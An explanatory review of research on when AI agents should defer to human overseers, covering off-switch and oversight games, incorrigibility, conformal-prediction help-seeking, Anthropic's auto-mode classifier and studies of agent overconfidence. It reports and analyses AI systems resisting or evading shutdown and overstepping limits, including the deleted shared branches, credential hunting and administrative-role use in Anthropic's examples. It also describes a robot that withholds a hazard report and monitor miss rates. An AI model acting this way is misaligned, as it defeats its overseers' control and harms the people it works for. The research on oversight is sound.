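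Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of a misleading reply can make asking worse than acting. In one example, an assistant is considering an expensive hotel whose value to its client could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking it is worth 40 on average, and proposing it first is worth 40.5 if the client always replies accurately. But the client might mumble, lie or be mistaken about what they want, and if more than about 1.2% of replies are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making the assistant more confident.

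These agents would still be willing to hear the answer, because hearing it doesn't oblige them to follow it. If the overseer errs 10% of the time, a refusal lowers the agent's probability only from 0.95 to 0.68, and merging would still be worth about 8. An agent that treats the refusal as evidence would therefore merge the records anyway. The 7% limit is the error rate above which a refusal no longer changes the agent's decision.

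Neth accepts that overriding a refusal can be reasonable if the agent's initial beliefs are sensible. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly. If they must instead correctly specify the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences, Neth doubts that their task is any easier. The theorem also assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can have reason to avoid information altogether, because the information might mislead it.

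In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) defend some disobedience. In their model, a robot can either follow a person's orders or treat them as clues to what the person wants. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well by acting on its best estimate of their preferences, and does better if the person sometimes errs. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the person was less reliable, the robot could eventually gain more by disobeying, but it learned more slowly.

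### When the agent's beliefs leave something out

All this depends on the robot having an accurate model of the person. Milli and colleagues describe each action by a list of features the person may care about, and tested what happens when the robot's list is wrong. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still ended up doing as well as possible. It obeyed too little when relevant features were missing, and could then do worse than a robot that always obeyed. In the customer database, an agent whose list leaves out sales teams would have to treat the overseer's instruction to keep both entries as a mistake.

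Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first ten orders regardless, then check how often its own method would have agreed with a person's first order. The method they recommend picks the preferences that make the person's orders most likely, and it follows a first order whenever any preferences it can represent would justify that order. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the robot's list of features is incomplete, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots with this check did better when features were missing and no worse when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

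Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes faults that no such reasoning would catch. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to satisfy preferences that only the person knows. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. It will then take the risky action whatever the person says, because both values are greater than 1. The person therefore has a 5% chance of losing 50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person would be better off without the robot.

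Letting the person order a shutdown partway through doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to comply. The theorems about deference assume the robot's beliefs about the person's preferences are correct, so they don't apply to it. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. The payoff is then 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

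Hard-coding also fails if the robot can avoid the point where the person could stop it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes a working robot shut down too, so it achieves nothing. If the reward only matches what the robot would have received by carrying on, whether it avoids the button depends on whether doing so happens to bring it a small loss or gain.

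Carey also finds a gap in the check that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose the agent's software logs "archive" and "delete" as a single action, "remove". The overseer archives old records, and the agent passes the check perfectly by predicting "remove" every time, but it deletes the records once it starts working alone.

For these reasons Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when the rest of the system has serious errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this separation within the agent's goals, by requiring that preferences about shutdown and preferences about outcomes not depend on each other.

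### The agent that has learned all it can

An agent can also stop deferring without any fault in its code, because it has become confident. Above *p* = 0.60, the advantage of deferring in the merging example is 60 × (1 − *p*), which shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 1. The formula gives the same result whether the agent is confident because it is right or because it never considered the true explanation. After two hundred approvals, the database agent may reasonably stop asking about merges, including the one the sales teams would object to.

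Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers this a basic flaw in using uncertainty to keep a machine under control. MIRI calls it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but infers them by a slightly wrong method, so it would settle on the wrong goal even with all the evidence. People notice and try to switch it off. In the off-switch game, the machine can act, stop or wait for their decision. A capable machine could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it has learned everything they could have told it, and then act. By its own standards this is better than being off, because it gets the information and keeps control.

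Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a game in which the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. They acknowledge this limitation, noting that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

Astral Codex Ten reports an exchange between MIRI and Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. One of MIRI's objections was that designers who can't write down human preferences can't write down a correct rule for inferring them either. Russell compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing a procedure to compute the answer is much easier than guessing it and counts as real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct inference rule would be simpler than a full description of human preferences, but he answered that a machine with a correct rule would not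 need an off switch and one with an incorrect rule would still resist being switched off. Russell also maintained that a machine that starts with weak assumptions and learns gradually would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the machine's initial beliefs allow for the right goal. If they do, enough evidence will lead the machine to that goal, and it can then stop deferring with little harm. If they don't, it will become confident in a wrong goal and explain away every objection. The argument therefore shows that uncertainty about goals is a poor safeguard against a badly designed agent, but it does much less to weaken the case for a well-designed agent asking while it still has something to learn.

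The argument also assumes that the agent can learn what it needs without deferring, but watching people may not be enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when two goals can call for the same action, an observer who sees a person take that action cannot become certain which goal they have. Suppose the overseer deletes a second entry that belongs to the same sales team as the first. They might want one entry per customer or one per team. Even after watching a thousand deletions like this, the agent could not be certain whether to merge entries from different teams.

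### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant, but an agent that has just read through a codebase or database often knows things its overseer doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that always deferring can then be a mistake, even if the person is perfectly rational and asking them takes no time or effort.

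In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the agent knows whether its code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
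|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1. The best policy is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. When asked, the user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the overall average rises to 1.75. Running legacy code without asking lowers the payoff slightly on version 2.0, where the code fails harmlessly, but raises it more on version 1.0, where the user would have refused.

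Garber and colleagues prove that an agent never needs to ask if it knows everything relevant that the user knows, and that it can always leave the decision to the user if the reverse is true. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent should always ask if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the agent should run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the agent send a limited message before it acts can also make it defer less. But if it can report everything it has seen, it can always leave the decision to the user. In the file example, this would raise the average payoff to 2 because the user could avoid both kinds of failure.

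Garber and colleagues are still cautious about an agent that acts alone, because the reasoning that lets it run harmless legacy code would let a more powerful system avoid shutdown. They suggest that designers may have to give up some performance to strengthen the agent's incentive to defer.

### An overseer who is not always looking

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to a task with many steps. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses whether to go ahead or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Both choose at the same time, because a person can't watch everything. The person can change the action or stop the agent only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee that step.

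Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, the person is no worse off whenever the agent gains by going ahead at some step instead of asking. The first condition is that a single shared quantity measures how much either player gains by changing their own policy. The second is that the person doesn't benefit from simply being asked. This second condition might not hold for an overseer who uses the agent's questions to keep up with the project.

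The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem then follows, since whatever raises the agent's score raises the person's. Overman and Bayati also show that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is a safe pair that needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without making the pair unsafe. But someone has to list the unsafe actions in every situation. For the database, the designer would already have to know that the sales teams need both entries, which is the kind of fact the agent was supposed to learn by deferring.

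One experiment tested the idea on a simulated agent that had learned to cross a grid before lava was put in its path. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know where the agent was going, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The two learned separately, and after 2,500 rounds of training the agent no longer entered the lava. The rate at which the agent asked and the overseer oversaw fell from about 50% to 28%, with most of the remaining oversight near the lava. So an overseer who knows less than the agent about how to do the task can still be worth asking if they know what the agent must avoid.

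A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant has vague instructions, such as to make a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without being told what to buy. Two 30-billion-parameter language models played the assistant and the overseer, and learned to coordinate the assistant's requests with the overseer's checks at risky steps. Overman and Bayati built the scenarios so that asking and overseeing together always prevented the harm. No people took part, so the test doesn't measure how well a real overseer would judge each request.

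### Why a robot might not report a hazard

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines the two kinds of ignorance. The agent knows whether its plan is dangerous, and the person knows how much the danger matters to them. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator on the floor can't see this and puts the chance of a faulty bracket at 0.30.

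If the bracket is sound, the robot will probably finish 30% faster, which the operator values at 500. If it is faulty, the stack has a 70% chance of toppling (−1,000) and the robot has a 20% chance of dropping the item (−700). The expected value of the retrieval is +430 with a sound bracket and −840 with a faulty one. Asking loses 100, and stopping the robot loses nothing more.

| Bracket | Robot goes ahead | Robot asks, operator allows it | Robot asks, operator stops it |
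|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +430 | +330 | −100 |
| Faulty | −840 | −940 | −100 |

Suppose the robot detects a faulty bracket. If asking would lead the operator to stop the retrieval, the robot should ask. But an operator who thinks the request is routine will rely on their earlier estimate of a 0.30 chance of a fault. The retrieval then has an expected value of 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so they will allow it. They would stop the robot only if they put the chance of a fault above about 0.34. The robot predicts this, so it compares −940 for asking with −840 for going ahead, and it doesn't ask. The stack will probably fall, although the robot had detected the fault and the operator would have wanted to stop the retrieval.

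The robot and the operator can fix this by agreeing that the robot will ask only when it has found a fault. The operator then knows from a request that the bracket is faulty, and stops the robot. Because the robot is uncertain about the operator's preferences, Tong gives a probability of 0.5 that they are the ones above, and otherwise the operator would want the retrieval to go ahead even with a faulty bracket. Compared with never asking, the agreement is worth 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval on average. It is worth having whenever the robot thinks the probability that the operator would want to stop it is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The operator's earlier estimate of the chance of a fault no longer matters.

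Without such an agreement, the operator may learn from accidents. In this example, a stack topples or an item falls 90% of the time with a faulty bracket and never with a sound one, so the first hazardous retrieval will usually be enough to teach the operator, but only after something has toppled or fallen. The robot could instead ask, even though it expects the operator to let the first request through. If the operator later realises what the request meant, they will stop the robot next time. Tong shows that always asking about a fault is better than never asking if the probability that the operator would want to stop the robot exceeds 0.12 divided by the weight given to the next round, or about 0.13 with a weight of 0.9. Tong doesn't compare this policy with learning from accidents or determine the best policy over many rounds.

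The agreement also depends on the robot not asking too often. Suppose it asks about every faulty bracket and a fraction *x* of the sound ones, and an operator with the preferences above stops it each time. On Tong's numbers, the gain falls from 96 to 96 − 220.5*x*, because the robot is penalized for the extra questions and the operator stops safe retrievals. The gain disappears when the robot asks about roughly 44% of the sound brackets. If it asks about every retrieval, the operator learns nothing from a request and goes back to allowing them all. An agent that sends its overseer dozens of identical approval prompts has the same problem, unless it says in the prompt what it has found.

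## Rules that do not rely on the agent's own confidence

Most of the rules described so far rely on the agent's own probability estimates. An agent that reports 96% confidence but is right only 82% of the time will choose badly, even if it weighs the consequences carefully. Designers can instead base the decision to ask on the agent's past record, on how closely the present case resembles cases a person has already answered, or on the kind of action the agent is about to take. These approaches depend less on the agent's confidence, but more on whether the record, the measure of resemblance or the classification of actions can be trusted.

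### A cut-off fitted on past cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to choose which of a model's possible answers to keep, so that the right answer is among them with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes four next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model assigns each option a confidence, and KnowNo keeps every option at or above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

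The designer sets the cut-off using cases with known answers. Suppose the designer of the database agent knows which of nine pairs of customer records are duplicates, and the agent's confidence in the correct answer for each pair was 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.71, 0.40 and 0.08. To keep the correct answer in 90% of new cases, the designer sets the cut-off at the lowest of these numbers, 0.08. If a new pair comes from the same source as the nine, the agent is equally likely to have the least confidence in the correct answer for any of the ten. The new pair's correct answer therefore has a one in ten chance of falling below the cut-off.

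The same reasoning works for any number of past cases *N* and any tolerated failure rate ε. The designer sorts the confidences from highest to lowest and uses the one in position

⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The agent then keeps the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For an 80% target, the position is eighth and the cut-off is 0.40. For a 95% target it is tenth, which doesn't exist in a list of nine, so the agent would have to keep every option and always ask. A 95% target needs at least 19 past cases.

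The proof uses only the order of the confidences, so the guarantee holds even if the numbers are far too high. In the running example, the agent gives 0.90 to "duplicates" and 0.10 to "separate customers". With a cut-off of 0.08, it keeps both answers, since both score above the cut-off, and asks. The cut-off is that low because of a single past pair that the agent got wrong with high confidence. With a cut-off of 0.40, it would keep only "duplicates" and delete the records without asking.

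Ren and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about whole tasks by assuming that the person picks the correct option whenever it is on the list and stops the robot whenever it isn't. The task then fails only when KnowNo has dropped the correct option, so the success rate is also at least 1 − ε.

### A guarantee on average

The guarantee covers all cases together, including those that a person decides. An agent with a 90% target might ask about 60 pairs of records out of 100 and act alone on the other 40. Conformal prediction allows all ten failures to fall among those 40, in which case the agent is right in only 75% of the cases it handles alone, far below the 95% that the costs in the example require. The designer chooses a failure rate for the whole job, and the costs of an error and of a question matter only if the designer considers them when choosing it.

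The 90% is also an average over the sets of past cases that the designer might have collected. With nine cases, about 13% of sets would produce a cut-off that keeps the correct answer less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and aimed slightly above their target rate so that they would meet it for 99% of such sets. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for tasks with a single decision and four hours for longer ones.

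Errors add up in a task with several steps, so KnowNo scores each past task by the lowest confidence the model assigned to a correct step. A cut-off fitted to these scores gives a guarantee about whole tasks.

### KnowNo on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which appeared in its instructions, with a target success rate of 75%. They also tested it on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. One of that robot's instructions was "place the bowl in the microwave" when there were two bowls on the counter and one was metal. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence reaches a set level, and tuned that method to produce plans as good as KnowNo's.

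| Robot | Method | Tasks completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm | KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting arm | Adding up confidence | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting arm | Never asking | 38% | – |
| Kitchen robot | KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot | Adding up confidence | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot | Never asking | 51% | – |

KnowNo succeeded about as often as the simpler method and asked fewer questions. But the sorting arm still asked at least one question in 92% of its trials, so a person had to be available almost all the time. Some of these questions were unavoidable because the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous.

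KnowNo asks for help more often when its language model is worse. Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks, without running the robot, and GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last options on the list regardless of their content. KnowNo still chose a correct plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

The number of questions also doesn't show whether the questions were good. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) describe a robot that is told to fetch a soda and asks whether the person wants Coke, Sprite or an apple. KnowNo's measure counts this as a success because the list includes the drink the person wants. Liang and colleagues separately measure how often a robot asks when the instruction is clear, how often it acts confidently but wrongly, and how often its questions include options that don't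 fit the instruction. Before setting the confidences, their system looks up three similar past instructions, each with an explanation of which options were right. They report that this kept the statistical guarantee while reducing unnecessary questions. The guarantee holds even when the confidences are poor, but better confidences reduce the burden on the person.

The kitchen robot had a correct plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that this never happens. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its robot generates several sequences of movements and predicts the result of each. A model that handles both images and text then compares the predicted results with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one sequence passes the cut-off, the robot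 executes it. If several do, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control and later learns from what they did. This separates brief questions about preferences from requests for demonstrations, which demand much more of the person. The paper reports a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier systems that did not fit a cut-off to past cases.

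### When new cases stop resembling old ones

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose 80% of past customer records belonged to households and 20% to companies, and the agent keeps the right answer for 95% of households and 70% of companies. The overall rate is 90%, as guaranteed. If the company using the agent then buys a supplier that serves businesses and the proportions reverse, the rate falls to 75%, even though the agent has not changed.

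*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports an artificial test in which the standard method fell short of its promised rate after a change of this kind. The paper proposes estimating which group each new case belongs to and adjusting the cut-off to match, which restored the rate in that test. In another test, on detecting false statements by language models, the standard method stayed roughly on target but varied more. The correction needs a reliable way to recognise the groups, so it can't help with a kind of customer that has never appeared in the records.

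### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) have the agent ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. In their model, an agent faces a long series of decisions, each with some risk of catastrophe, which they define as irreparable harm. At each step the agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never finds out how risky its own actions were. Its chance of getting through the whole series is the product of its chances at each step, so a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step gives it only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

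Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case the agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next.

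For example, with 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions, the agent has no answer for at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess in them, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and the average is 1 in 40,000. But the agent repeats these mistakes so often that its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole series is at best about 1 in 77,000. To do much better, it would have to ask in most of the sections, but in the proof the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions.

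The rate of asking can fall towards zero if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. "Simple enough" means that the mentor's rule belongs to a class of possible rules that the agent knows, and that this class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule for every combination of answers. Rules of the form "delete if at least X% of the text matches" have a VC dimension of 1. X can be set to give either answer for one pair of records, but no X would delete the worse match of two pairs and keep the better one. In the earlier example, the VC dimension is 10,000, because the safe actions can form any combination.

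The situations also must not cluster too tightly around a few points. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class of rules must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the simple percentage rule does not meet.

The mentor's answers must also carry over to similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk can be no more than a constant times the distance between the two situations.

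### What "unfamiliar" means in the proofs

The agent first chooses the action it would take, favouring rules that have predicted the mentor's answers well. It then finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor took that action. If the distance between that situation and the current one is above a set limit, it asks the mentor again. The agent can therefore be close enough to past cases to keep a pair of customer records without asking, but not to delete the pair. Two hundred deletions made without asking would not bring the next one within the limit, because the agent measures distance only from situations in which the mentor answered.

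The guarantee holds because learning from the mentor limits how often the agent chooses differently from the mentor, and the distance limit keeps each such mistake small by ensuring that the mentor has taken the same action in a similar case. The agent also occasionally asks the mentor questions at random, so it keeps learning even in familiar situations.

This first result covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends it to an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world where its actions can permanently change what it faces next. Without help, such an agent may have to choose between two untried actions without knowing which leads to high rewards forever and which to low rewards forever. If it can ask a mentor for help, then under similar conditions its average reward approaches the mentor's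 while its rate of asking approaches zero.

That can take a very long time. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed limit on questions over *T* steps grows in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Halving the guaranteed limit on the rate of asking therefore requires a series 2^(2*n* + 2) times as long, which is 16 times for *n* = 1 and about four million times for *n* = 10. A real agent might ask fewer questions than the limit allows, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of past cases could help a great deal. But they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

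It also needs a perfect measure of distance, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building such a detector is still a major open problem. If the database agent's measure ignores shared company accounts, the agent will treat two customers who share an account as an ordinary pair of duplicates and won't ask a human. The designer has to trust the agent's measure of similarity instead of its confidence.

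Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a deliberately pessimistic version of the agent's own estimate of its future rewards instead of measuring distance. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for a reward as low as −*L*. After long experience of good rewards, the agent expects more of them as long as conditions stay familiar. In a new situation, its experience no longer rules out the very low reward, so its estimate falls. When the estimate reaches −1, a mentor takes over. For example, suppose *L* is 100 and the agent expects a reward of 1 unless a disaster permanently lowers it to −100. The mentor then takes over when the agent puts the chance of disaster at about 2%.

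In Ebtekar and Cohen's theory, a moment counts as new if a short computer program could pick it out of the agent's history, such as "the first deletion of a record with two sales teams". They prove that the agent will not bring about any sufficiently simple kind of event on its own before a mentor has done so. The agent also comes to perform about as well as its best mentor while handing over less and less often. These proofs concern an ideal reasoner that no computer can run exactly, so they support pessimism about new situations but don't show how well a practical version would work.

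### Fixed gates

A designer without representative past cases or a good measure of novelty can still list actions that the agent must not take alone. For the database, the simplest rule would be to ask before every deletion. For the hundred deletions in the first section's table, this costs 500 with either agent. Letting the agent decide when to ask costs 350 with the discerning agent and 1,000 with the overconfident one. The rule limits the damage from an agent with poor judgement, though it wastes some of the overseer's time when the agent's judgement is good.

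Gates are particularly useful against a confident agent that goes beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of incidents. Some agents treated a routine request as permission for much more. One was asked to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project) and began deleting branches from the shared server as well. Another was told "cancel my job" and picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Other agents tried to work around an obstacle. When its login failed partway through a task, one agent began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another tried to go ahead with a deployment that had failed a preliminary check.

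Anthropic calls much of this behaviour overeager. The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but it lacks authority, like the agent that finds unused subscriptions to cancel. A rule against deleting shared branches would stop it no matter how confident it was.

### From approval prompts to a separate check

Claude Code's approval prompts were a simple gate, but users approved nearly all of them, often apparently out of habit, so Anthropic replaced them with an automated check called auto mode. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). On October 22, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

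Auto mode sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Claude Code can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because users can review and undo those changes. A classifier, which is a separate language model, decides whether to allow or block most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

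The classifier has more than twenty default rules, which cover irreversible destruction, sending internal data outside, weakening security, running untrusted code, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier checks an action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

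The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or reasoning. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier therefore treats a deletion the same way whether the agent is 99% sure of it or only 60% sure. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at catching overeager behaviour.

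When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. This is also a deferral rule, but it depends on the number of blocked actions instead of the agent's probability of success.

Anthropic describes three cases in which auto mode stopped agents run by its own staff. One agent tried to publish a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal drive. A second tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and delete resources that training jobs were using. A third was told to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control. In each case, the agent then found a safer way or consulted the user.

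### How well the check works

The classifier has two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first one flags. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions. Alone, the first stage would block 8.5% of the ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of the overeager ones. With both stages, auto mode blocks 0.4% of the ordinary actions but misses 17% of the overeager ones.

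The value of the second stage depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, it prevents about 800 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile if that action would do less harm than the 800 blocks. A needless block usually just makes the agent try another way, so the second stage may well do more harm than good when the agent is working on a production database.

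With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of important infrastructure.

Some evidence comes from real use. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Another limitation is that a language model did the grading.

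### Context and missing facts

The main objection to gates is that the same action can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one could be a serious leak. A rule that treats both the same way will either interrupt ordinary work or allow the leak.

Anthropic has responded by giving the classifier more context. It now checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After changes like these, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. But a classifier that weighs context is no longer a fixed rule, so its users have to trust its judgement, which can be wrong in the same ways as an agent's.

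The classifier also deliberately doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, because a file or web page could contain instructions planted by an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, when the user hasn't named a target, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the database example, the classifier wouldn't receive the billing histories, so it could stop every deletion or allow every deletion that fits the user's request, but it couldn't pick out the one pair of records that belongs to two different people.

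A gate also does nothing until the agent attempts a restricted action. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes thirty steps to build a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal rather than calendar quarters. None of those steps is dangerous, so no gate would have made the agent stop and ask.

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of such a delay by removing information from tasks and supplying it at fixed points during the work. They counted a task as successful if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The following results are for a missing goal on a set of tasks that required the agent to use various software tools.

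| When the agent learned the goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| From the start | 80% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

A gate just before the agent publishes or sends its work would come too late to help with a misunderstood goal, but it could still help with a missing rule or limit. When Gulati and colleagues withheld a constraint from agents repairing software, the agents succeeded 68% of the time if they learned it 90% of the way through, compared with 56% if they never learned it and 81% if they learned it near the start. The results on goals and on limits both come from small numbers of tasks. They suggest that gates work best for limits a designer can state in advance, and that the agent has to ask about the goal early, before it has done anything a gate would catch.

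## Whether agents can tell when they will be wrong

Gates cover only the actions a designer has thought to list. For everything else, an agent that compares options must rely on its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose the database agent is right about the customer records 90% of the time but believes it is right 99% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 1 from deleting them. A check also carries a loss of 1 and a question a loss of 5, so neither looks worthwhile, and the agent deletes the records at once. The true expected loss from deleting them is 10, compared with about 3.2 for the policy of running up to two checks.

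Underconfidence does less damage here. An equally accurate agent that believes it is right only half the time will ask about every record, because even a run of successful checks would take too long to convince it otherwise. It loses 5 per record, 1.8 more than necessary, while the overconfident agent loses 6.8 more than necessary. Asking every time also limits its loss to 5 per record. If both agents were right only 70% of the time, the underconfident agent would still lose 5, but the overconfident one would lose 30.

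### Predictions before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (February 2026) tested how well agents predict their own success. They used three models and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success before the work began, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and after the code was finished. In another version, the second agent had to look for bugs in the finished code before estimating.

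| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. Researchers usually measure this discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a success has a higher estimate than a failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Kaddour and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals are in brackets below.

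| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
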